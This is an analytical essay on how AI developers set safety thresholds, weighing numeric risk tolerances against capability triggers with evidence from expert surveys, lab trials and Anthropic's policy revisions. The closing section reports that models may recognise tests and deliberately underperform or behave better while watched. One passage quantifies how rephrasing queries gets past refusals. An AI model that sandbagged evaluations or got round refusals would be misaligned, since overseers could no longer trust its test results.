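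With a limit in place, a company's risk estimates affect whether a release goes ahead or where the trigger should be, whereas otherwise the company can commission an estimate, read it and carry on as before. Committing to a limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide, after seeing an uncomfortable estimate, that this much risk was acceptable all along, though it gives the company more reason to produce a low estimate.

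The remaining argument is that regulations prescribing particular safeguards may lock in measures that soon become outdated. If regulators set a tolerance instead, companies can look for cheaper or more effective ways to meet it. This makes the regulators' job harder, because they must check the reasoning behind each company's risk estimate and may need to produce their own.

Some people object that a general-purpose technology has too many uses for its maker to foresee or be responsible for them all, just as an electricity company cannot be responsible for everything its customers do. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts already face this problem, since someone who causes a harm is not always liable for it. Whoever sets a tolerance must specify which effects count. They think tolerances are best suited to single events that cause great harm, where there is no other company between the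 developer and the user that could be held responsible instead.

The period a limit covers also matters. A limit on harm within 12 months of a release would fit the business year, but it would exclude harm from a weapon that takes several years to build.

Later work on thresholds has largely followed this more cautious approach. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) expects capability tests to remain among the most important inputs, and proposes combining them with other information to make thresholds more specific and more quantitative. Anterola and colleagues use their calculation to help set cyber triggers, not to decide whether to release a model. They found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons.

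Koessler and colleagues' approach gives companies back some of the discretion that Campos wanted to remove, because a company can nearly always find a reason to distrust an estimate. But if estimates are often wrong by a factor of ten, a strict rule would sometimes stop a safe model or let a dangerous one through. So the choice between the two positions depends mostly on how accurate the estimates are. Koessler and colleagues agree that tolerances should have more influence as estimates improve.

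### Gaps in current practice

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026), the most recent broad review of the field, criticizes triggers as companies now use them but does not conclude that numbers would solve the problem. According to the review, triggers mainly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect outside factors, such as who the attackers are. Companies then have safeguards that are not tied to a specific harm, so it is harder to justify them or judge how strong they need to be.

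Companies also use triggers differently. Ziosi and colleagues note that Meta's first framework used them mostly to stop a release or halt development, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks call for specific protections at successive levels. Many companies leave out the safety margin that the EU's Code of Practice requires. The margin is meant to allow for tests that understate a model's abilities, improvements after testing, and safeguards that fail. With a margin, the company in the worked example might act when the chance of making the weapon reached 10%, even though its calculation allowed 15%.

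Companies also usually assess each danger separately and do not explain how they would combine the results into an overall judgement. If a company accepted a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 from each of ten unrelated dangers, it would be accepting a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000 that at least one of them occurred. Ziosi and colleagues leave open how to add up different risks, and whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

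They also describe risk modelling for frontier AI as nascent, and warn that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when used to compare different kinds of risk or allocate resources. This weakens the argument that tolerances would let companies treat all dangers alike. Companies can compare two kinds of weapon by the deaths they cause, but they have no common unit for deaths and privacy violations. Henry Papadatos co-wrote both the paper and SaferAI's framework, so the paper's criticism of triggers is not wholly independent of SaferAI's.

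In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (2025), Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed earlier complaints that the frameworks were too vague, too narrow and too hard for outsiders to verify. Pistillo proposed two additions. The first is a standard list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model must have before it can acquire a dangerous one. Companies would use these in place of their own loosely worded triggers. Testers could then detect the danger earlier, and outsiders could check for something clearer than "meaningfully improved assistance", a phrase from OpenAI's first framework.

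Pistillo acknowledges that experts may disagree about which skills belong on the list. He also acknowledges that an ISO standard usually takes about three years to develop, while AI abilities change much faster. He suggests that companies work through the Frontier Model Forum to start with the skills they can already agree on, and leave standards bodies to complete the list.

His second addition is a commitment to make a safety case for each new system, at least before developing it further, before using it internally and before releasing it. If the company could not make a convincing case, it would have to strengthen its safeguards and, ideally, commit to going no further until it could make one. The company would also use the results to update the framework, so a weak case would lead it to revise its rules as well as its plans for that model.

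Pistillo expects safety cases to provide the probability assessment that the frameworks lack, because they are meant to show that the chance of catastrophe is below an acceptable threshold. A company would need to know that threshold before making such a case. He also describes current AI safety cases as best guesses, well short of the quantified guarantees found in nuclear power and aviation.

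## Whether the risk can be estimated well enough to act on

Developers' most common reason for preferring capability triggers is that nobody can yet estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe reliably. Many supporters of numeric tolerances agree. Koessler and colleagues called risk estimates "still highly unreliable" in the same paper that recommended tolerances. The two sides disagree about whether a company can learn enough from a poor estimate to act on it.

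### Why the estimates are poor

The Frontier Model Forum argues mainly that developers have few past incidents to count and that AI systems may fail in unfamiliar ways. Anthropic described similar problems from its first months of applying its policy in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). Each new generation of models had abilities that were hard to anticipate, and experts disagreed about how new abilities might cause harm, even in relatively established fields such as chemical and biological weapons. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the published research, found that studies of AI and biological risk were at an early stage and often speculative or limited in method and transparency.

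Researchers add that terrorists and criminals adapt. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) criticized the American government for estimating the risk of terrorism in much the same way as the risk of earthquakes or equipment failures. Attackers, unlike earthquakes, can respond to a risk analysis. If they expect defenders to have prepared for the attacks that experts rank as most likely, and therefore avoid those attacks, the ranking becomes wrong.

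Estimates can mislead even if attackers never see them. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from each attack to 200,000. On a conventional analysis, the attackers will choose B, so the defender should defend only against B. But suppose the attackers can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance they learn that it will and go ahead with it. Otherwise they switch to A. Defending only against B would then save 540,000 lives on average, and splitting the defence would save 576,000. Even if the experts' estimates of 30% and 60% are both correct, the conventional analysis gives the wrong answer because it ignores what the attackers will learn.

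An AI company has a similar problem, since attackers can probe its safeguards and look for the weakest. Capability triggers do not remove this problem, because a company that blocks help with one kind of weapon still has to guess whether attackers will turn to another. Brown and Cox do not rule out modelling such behaviour. They recommend modelling what attackers could find out, or planning for a set of possible probabilities.

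The information needed for an estimate is also scattered. A company can see how people use its models, while police and intelligence agencies know more about who is planning attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) found in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that victims often keep attacks quiet to protect their reputations, and that criminals reveal little beyond their successes. They suggested that future work use the kind of privileged data that Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind had used. According to Murray and colleagues' paper on methods, the DeepMind team used more than 12,000 real incidents to find the most expensive steps in a cyberattack, then measured how much AI reduced their cost, without having to estimate how many attacks would occur.

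### How the errors multiply

These difficulties affect the calculation for the previous section's hypothetical weapon. In that example, the number of attempts and the rise in each attempt's chance of success together added 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack. Suppose each of those two inputs could be ten times too high or too low.

| Case | Attempts a year | Rise in each attempt's chance of success | Added yearly chance of an attack |
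|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 0.2 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Central | 50 | 2 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| High | 500 | 20 in a million | 1 in 100 |

A company with a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 could be a hundred times below its limit or a hundred times above it.

The low and high cases are extremes because each requires both figures to be wrong by the full amount in the same direction. Suppose each tenfold range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the two errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The 90% range for the result runs from about 1 in 260,000 to 1 in 385. This range is narrower, but its upper end is still nearly 700 times its lower end, and each further uncertain step would widen it.

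The company would also have to decide which number to compare with its tolerance. Under the same assumptions, the middle estimate is 1 in 10,000, but the average of all the possible values is about seven times higher, because high values raise the average much more than low values reduce it. The model's estimated risk would just meet the tolerance if the company used the middle estimate but far exceed it if the company used the average. Expected deaths depend on the average, so a company that ignored the high end of its range would understate them.

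### Estimates of AI-aided cyberattacks

Researchers at SaferAI have tried to make such estimates anyway, beginning with a single step of one attack. Their pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, concerned a criminal group trying to break into one of the largest American companies. They asked experts how likely the group would be to create and install working malware if it had unrestricted use of a language model. The experts gave an estimate for each of five Cybench tasks, assuming each time that the task was the hardest the model could reliably solve.

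The researchers invited 20 experts, and seven answered all the questions in a two-hour online workshop. The researchers then discarded the answers of two people who misunderstood the question. The experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI, which forecasters had estimated in a separate study. They thought the models of the time would raise this to between 30% and 35%, and a model able to solve the most advanced tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

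The individual answers for the hardest task were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%. Their average, about 58%, is far from every one of them. The experts had worked in two groups, and both low answers came from the same group. Its members thought that writing malware for a real network was much messier than solving an isolated puzzle, and that few criminals knew how to use a language model well. The other group thought that many criminals had limited technical skills and would gain a lot from a model that could solve such difficult puzzles. The researchers concluded that adding more puzzles would not help, because the experts disagreed about what success on a puzzle implied for a real attack. They recommended tests closer to real attacks, such as trials comparing people with and without a model.

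Nine months later, Murray and colleagues published models of nine complete attacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state agencies. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert made 50 estimates for a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company, and revised them after a discussion. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

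In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available in October 2025 increased the expected yearly damage. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage from each attack, than about the chance that a step would succeed. Part of this difference may be mathematical, since a probability can't exceed 100% but the number of attackers has no upper limit. The disagreement still supports the developers' case for capability triggers, because a company testing for one doesn't have to estimate things like the number of attackers.

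Murray and colleagues compared human and simulated experts on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In the final calculation, the humans' estimate of how much AI multiplied the damage could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. A company could therefore cut its reported risk by a factor of ten by replacing human experts with simulated ones, without changing its model or safeguards.

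In the two remaining scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead very skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the decrease came from how they expressed uncertainty. Their ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the original estimates, which had long tails of high values, and this lowered the average. A reader who saw only the final figures could mistake this effect for evidence that AI made the attacks less dangerous.

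The risk models also leave out the developer's safeguards, improvements in defence and new kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and consider comparisons between risks more useful. The figures for current AI are already outdated. They assume an AI model that solves 55% of Cybench tasks, and less than a year later OpenAI's Astra reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity.

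Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) use coarser numbers. As Murray and colleagues describe the method, assessors multiply the probabilities that a model has a dangerous capability, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. They express likelihood in broad bands of odds and combine it with severity to place the risk on a ten-level scale. Bands make an estimate look less precise without making it more accurate. If each band covered a factor of ten, the range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 would still span four bands, and the assessors would have to choose one.

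### Estimates of AI-aided epidemics

Biological weapons are harder to study because attacks are rare. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) covers only attacks in which one to five people release a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. It assumes that future AI would enable a further 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and would also help attackers plan.

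His model starts with the number of people who could make such a virus and avoid being stopped, which rises from about 89,000 to 981,000 with AI. It then estimates the fraction of them who would try each year, which is well below one in a million for most of the groups in the model. About one release in five would grow into an epidemic, and a typical epidemic would kill 2.5 million people.

Righetti estimated that, if nobody added safeguards, AI would raise the yearly probability of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0% and expected deaths by about 12,000 a year. His 90% range for the probability was 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 13% with it. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their median estimates were 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it, and their ranges were almost as wide as his.

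Much of this uncertainty affects the estimates with and without AI equally. If Righetti has overestimated how often a released virus spreads, for example, both of his probabilities are too high by the same proportion. He can therefore be more confident that AI would multiply the risk several times than he can be about the risk's absolute size. This helps a company compare dangers or safeguards, but it helps less with applying a tolerance such as 1 in 10,000 a year, which limits the absolute size.

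The largest survey of experts on the subject is *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert estimated 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

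The median expert also estimated that, if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza, two safeguards would together cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. AI companies would make their models' restrictions harder to get around, and the law would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

The median estimates of the risk without further advances in AI are fairly close: 0.1% from Righetti's reviewers, 0.15% from Righetti and 0.3% from the larger study. But the questions differed, and the estimates were not independent. Righetti helped write the larger study. His reviewers gave their estimates after seeing his model, in a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute helped run. The medians also don't show how widely individuals disagreed.

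### Forecasts checked against results

Researchers have checked some of the assumptions behind these estimates. Most participants in the 2025 survey expected AI to match the best team of virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. By the experts' own reasoning, the current risk was therefore closer to the 1.5% estimate than to the 0.3% that most readers would take as the starting point.

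A later check found the opposite error. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete all three main tasks, compared with 12% of those who had only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40% for the novices with AI, and superforecasters were the most accurate, with 16%. Parry and colleagues found this ranking robust, but the size of the gaps is uncertain because the groups were small.

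Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test and overestimated how much mid-2025 AI would help a novice in a laboratory. Expecting more or less of AI overall would not have corrected both errors.

Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. Even among the people who had predicted the trial most accurately, answers differed more than seventyfold. Most of their disagreement must therefore have been about things other than the trial's result, such as how many people would try to cause an outbreak.

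After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates became much closer together. The participants had also seen one another's forecasts, so some of them may have changed their estimates to match the group rather than because of the results. When they imagined a new trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate rose to 0.7%. A company could use answers like these to turn a trial result into a rough estimate of risk.

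Nobody can check the estimate of the outbreak itself in the same way. The chance of ten years without an outbreak would be 97% if the yearly risk were 0.3%, and 86% if the risk were five times higher, so ten such years would barely help to distinguish the two.

Risk estimates are easier to check when the harm is common. Murray and colleagues argue that mistakes are easier to find in numerical estimates than in words such as "significantly". If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from cyberattacks by ten and yearly losses do not change, researchers can look for the faulty assumption. Estimates for cybercrime could improve this way much sooner than estimates for epidemics or for a loss of control over AI, which has no past cases.

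### The first reactor estimates

Supporters of quantitative estimates reply that nuclear engineers also started with poor data and improved with practice. But the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a frustrating search for accident probabilities that American officials began early in the Cold War and that lasted decades.

The first full estimate, known as WASH-1400, came out in October 1975. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission led the three-year, $3 million study. To estimate the chance of a kind of accident that had never happened, they used fault trees, which trace an accident back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. According to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, limited data made the calculations uncertain,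 but the study's summary presented very low probabilities with much more confidence than the data justified.

Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis. According to the NRC, the committee praised the method but criticized some "indefensible" calculations and the summary's "soothing tones". On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said his committee had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk of an accident. But he was sure the study's researchers had "greatly understated the uncertainty in their conclusions".

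The NRC accepted the committee's findings and told its staff to use the method cautiously, which discouraged them from using it much. Two months later, in 1979, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident restored the reputation of WASH-1400, which had identified small losses of coolant and operator mistakes as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown.

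Nobody had shown that the study's overall probability was right, and one accident could not confirm it. The study was still useful because it showed how a reactor was likely to fail. An AI company could likewise use a risk model to identify likely failures long before it could trust the model's overall probability. The NRC now gives probabilities a major role in regulation but combines them with engineers' judgement.

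AI companies will find this progress harder to repeat. A reactor runs for decades, so engineers can collect data on its pumps and valves to correct their estimates. Developers replace their models within months, and a new model may have abilities that change which attacks are possible. Ziosi and colleagues attribute the lack of a stable scientific consensus on frontier AI to this pace of change. AI risk also depends on attackers who look for new ways to defeat safeguards, and their behavior is harder to estimate than the failure of a reactor part.

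### Acting on a wide range

A wide range can still settle a decision if all of it falls on one side of the limit. Suppose a company allowed its model to add no more than 0.01 percentage points (1 in 10,000) to the yearly chance of the kind of epidemic that Righetti studied. His central estimates imply an increase of 0.85 points, which is 85 times the limit. Even the low ends of his two ranges differ by 0.13 points, or 13 times the limit. The company would not need a better estimate to conclude that it should add safeguards. Righetti compared expected damage with the level of harm that OpenAI's framework treats as severe, and similarly concluded that such a capability would probably require some targeted safeguards.

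This conclusion depends on whose range the company uses. A quarter of the people Parry and colleagues surveyed put the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak at 0.005% or less. If AI doubled a risk of 0.005%, the increase would be half the company's limit. A 90% range from one careful researcher describes that researcher's uncertainty and can leave out the views of many other informed people.

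Showing that safeguards are good enough is harder than showing that a model needs them. The median expert in the survey by Williams and colleagues thought safeguards would lower the risk to 0.4%, compared with 0.3% without the AI advance. The remaining increase of 0.1 percentage points is ten times the limit in the example but tiny compared with the disagreement among forecasters, so a company could not tell from these numbers whether it had met its tolerance. One of the safeguards, screening DNA orders, would also depend on governments and other companies.

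Brown and Cox suggest instead choosing the action that limits the worst expected loss across all the probabilities that seem possible. In their example, attackers can choose between two attacks. Defending against only one leaves a million people at risk if the attackers choose the other, while splitting the defence limits deaths from either attack to 200,000. The defender can see this without knowing which attack is more likely. An AI company could similarly prefer safeguards that work against many kinds of misuse, though it still would not know how much risk remained.

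Estimates can also help a company decide what to work on. Anthropic reported in 2024 that trying to make its threat models quantitative had been "helpful for deciding which capabilities and scenarios to prioritize". Setting priorities required knowing only which dangers were larger, so an error that affected all of them equally would not matter. The company did not use these rough numbers to set a limit on the probability of harm.

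SaferAI also replies that a company needs some view of the risk to choose a capability trigger. That is true if the company wants the trigger to keep risk below a particular level. But a company that has no idea how many groups will attempt an attack can still choose a trigger by setting it low. It would then risk paying for safeguards it did not need and delaying a useful model, and it would still need a rough idea of the danger to judge whether the caution was justified.

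For its capability triggers, Anthropic chose in advance which test results would indicate an intolerable risk, so that commercial pressure would not tempt it to relax its standards later. It acknowledged that this might produce "somewhat crude or arbitrary thresholds" and said it might explore adding other evidence, such as forecasts.

A numeric tolerance is easier to evade if the company can choose how to estimate the risk after it has seen the model. Koessler and colleagues warn that tolerances may encourage artificially low estimates. The SaferAI studies show how a company could produce one without inventing data, by picking sceptical experts, using simulated ones, or reporting the median instead of the average. Publishing the calculation would let outsiders find these choices, but many readers would see only the final number, as they did with the summary of WASH-1400. A company could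 reduce the problem by choosing the experts, the questions and how to combine the answers before it tests the model, as Anthropic did with its test results.

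## Whether tests can tell that a trigger has been reached

The developers' case for capability triggers depends on the claim that a company can tell whether a model has reached one. Anthropic's revisions to its policy are the longest public record of a company trying to do so. In October 2024, thirteen months after its first policy took effect, Anthropic stopped specifying in advance which test results would show that a model had reached a trigger.

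### From a pass mark to an argument

Under the second version of the policy, Anthropic's staff had to make an affirmative case that a model was still far enough from each trigger, using the best tests available at the time. Anthropic explained that tests chosen in advance could miss new dangers, or could indicate danger well before a model had any worrying capabilities. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one.

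Anthropic dropped a numeric safety margin at the same time. Its first policy had called for a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it tested and the point at which a trigger might apply, but the company decided the science was too immature to determine how big the buffer should be. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer. Some of its other tests left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic thought these lapses had created very little risk.

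Anthropic also decided that it had put one trigger in the wrong place. In 2023, it planned to apply stricter safeguards to any model that could copy itself and adapt to survive on its own. A year later, it concluded that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not justify those safeguards and should only prompt a closer look. Better tests would not have exposed the mistake, because a test can show that a model has reached a level but not that the level is dangerous.

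The new method reversed the burden of proof. Anthropic would now add safeguards once its staff could no longer argue that a model lacked a dangerous capability, instead of waiting for the model to reach a pass mark. In May 2025, the company activated its third tier of safeguards, which includes filters that block dangerous exchanges about biology and chemistry. Anthropic has since described its approach in such cases as precautionary. It had not established that its models could help a novice make a biological weapon, but it could no longer convincingly rule this out.

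By February 2026, much the same thing was happening with a trigger for models that could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as the trigger would have required. Two weeks later, when it announced its rewritten policy, Anthropic said it had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models had clearly come close to some triggers, but it could not tell whether they had passed them.

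### Why passing a quick test settles so little

Biology was Anthropic's main example. Its models now pass most of the tests the company can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, though it can't use them to show that the risk is high either.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model would give a novice significant help with a weapon. Any model that dangerous would pass a written biology test, but so would 80% of the models that are not dangerous. If the new model fails, the company can rule out the danger, which is why tests like this were useful while models failed them. If it passes, the chance that it is dangerous rises only from 20% to about 24%.

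In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model that passes these tests may still be of limited use to a novice, because experts write the test questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, may not notice a wrong answer, and still has to do the work by hand.

### A trial with 153 novices

Anthropic said it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" to get better evidence, but that the results were still ambiguous. It did not name the trial, but very probably meant Hong and colleagues' trial, whose result Parry and colleagues had asked forecasters to predict. The Frontier Model Forum, which includes Anthropic, helped pay for it, and Hong and colleagues thank four Anthropic employees and staff from five other AI companies for help with designing and running it.

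The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, with almost no experience of laboratory biology. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use AI models and the internet, and 76 to one that could use the internet but not AI tools, which were blocked. The models were the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen dangerous questions.

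The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. They received no instructions beyond the goal of each task, and had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

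Only four people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing human cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. It was also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone.

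A factor of 1.4 might count as the significant help that Anthropic's trigger requires, and a factor of 2.6 very likely would. Anthropic has not published a minimum factor, so even an exact result could have left people arguing about whether the models had reached the trigger.

The trial may also not reflect what a real attacker would experience. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and these steps would make a real attempt harder. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and a more practised user might have got better advice.

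### How large a trial would have to be

The trial was also too small for the result it got. Suppose that 5% of novices would succeed without AI and 10% with it, and that each group has 75 people. The standard error of the difference between the groups, a measure of how far it typically strays from the true value by chance, is:

√(0.05 × 0.95/75 + 0.10 × 0.90/75) ≈ 0.043

This is 4.3 percentage points, almost as large as the real difference of 5 points. By the usual standard of significance (a one-sided test at the 5% level), researchers would need a gap of about 7 points to conclude that AI helped. In roughly two trials out of three, the gap would be smaller than that, and they would miss a real doubling.

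Hong and colleagues reached a similar figure for their own trial, which had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. They had chosen its size assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. Their main result is compatible with AI having cut the completion rate by three-quarters or having multiplied it by 2.6.

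Researchers would need about 470 people in each group to detect a rise from 5% to 10% nine times out of ten. In the earlier example of an invented weapon, the trigger was a rise from 5% to 15%. A trial with 75 people per group would miss even this larger rise about a third of the time. So even a trigger that refers to something measurable can be hard to measure, particularly if it concerns a task at which almost everyone fails.

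Such trials also take too long to run before every release. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, according to a post for METR (2026) by a researcher who worked on the trial. The trial occupied a team of four for more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The researcher recommends running such trials about twice a year and using them to check what the quick tests mean, since the quick tests can still cover every new model. If a trial showed that a model needed stronger safeguards, its developer could tighten them. That works only if the risk is tolerable for a few months and the developer can reverse its decision, which it can't do once it has published the model's weights.

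### The automated-research trigger

Another of Anthropic's triggers concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Such AI could cause progress to become too fast for anyone to assess new models or protect against them. Anthropic added a trigger of this kind in 2024, split it in two in 2025, and has reworded it twice since the February 2026 rewrite.

Anthropic's February wording referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean that AI's abilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. A team that gets twice as much done does not necessarily make twice as much progress. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant AI's abilities improving twice as fast.

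Under Anthropic's April wording, a model would reach the trigger if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also reach the trigger if the company observed or expected progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, provided that automation was a plausible cause and the trend could lead to even greater acceleration.

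In July, Anthropic added the condition that progress must also be twice as fast as in the fastest extended period it observed before AI contributed significantly to the research. Suppose abilities improved by 10 points a year on some scale in that period, but other sources of progress have since slowed, so that abilities would now improve by 5 points a year without AI's help and 10 with it. This would meet the April condition of a doubled rate but not the July condition, which would require 20 points a year.

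Anthropic's reason was that the trigger should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, whereas a steady overall rate suggests that the existing trend will continue. The distinction is sensible, but it also made the trigger harder to reach just as the company's models were getting close to it. An outsider would struggle to tell whether Anthropic had clarified the rule or relaxed it. The company itself wrote that the trigger "has proven difficult to operationalize".

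No test of a model can measure how fast AI would be improving without AI's help, so people have to estimate it, as several did in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data, much of which had more than one plausible interpretation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes METR's estimate as progress about twice as fast as in the period from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. The trigger requires a doubling, so the range includes values both below and above the trigger, though METR's baseline is not exactly the same as Anthropic's.

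People drew different conclusions from this evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, thought the company seemed to have crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Anthropic had just told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

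On 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on its observations of current ones. A document dated the day before stated that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. But Anthropic settled the question with a forecast, and developers had favoured capability triggers largely to avoid relying on forecasts.

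METR also agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, even though they had plausibly passed the threshold. These two judgments are consistent if the trigger is an early warning. But this means the public could learn that a company had reached one of its most serious triggers and still know little about the danger. The public also could not check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

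### Judgements and scores at other companies

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also depend on judgement. METR's comparison of safety frameworks quotes OpenAI's definition of its Critical level as a "meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm". An internal safety group approves the accounts of possible harm on which each level is based. Before OpenAI added safeguards to its deep research tool, it described the tool as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. OpenAI read the evidence carefully, but someone else could have judged that the tool had already reached that threshold.

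Google DeepMind identifies the main routes by which a model could cause severe harm and sets each level at the smallest set of abilities those routes require. However, its first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons applies when a model's help to attackers with low or medium resources would result in additional "expected harm at severe scale". Taken literally, this is a risk threshold, because expected harm depends on how likely an attack is as well as how bad it would be. To apply it, the company would need to know roughly how many attackers there are, which a capability trigger is supposed to make unnecessary.

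Cybersecurity triggers are easier to test for than biological ones. A company can let a model attack real software on isolated machines and see whether the attack works, but nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a biological weapon. OpenAI first suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and could confirm it within weeks.

A company can avoid most of this ambiguity by using a test score as the trigger. METR singles out xAI and the smaller developer Magic for relying heavily on numeric benchmarks. Anyone with access to the model and the test can check whether the model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, the limit xAI set in 2025. But the score depends on how the test is run. If a model answers 5% of restricted queries and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 phrasings of a query has a 64% chance of getting an answer. Attempts are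 unlikely to be fully independent, so the real chance could be much lower, or higher if the person learns from each refusal.

Developers therefore often have to choose between a trigger that is easy to check and one that matters for safety. xAI can tell whether its model is below the limit, but not what that means for safety. Anthropic chose an ability that matters, but could not tell whether its models had it.

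### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests assume that a model behaves the same way during a test as afterwards. A model that can tell it is being tested might deliberately do badly to hide an ability, or behave better than it would in ordinary use. In its policy, Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will always be able to make a strong argument against the risk of sabotage, partly because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic considers strong hidden abilities unlikely in its models, but notes as a limitation of this analysis that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

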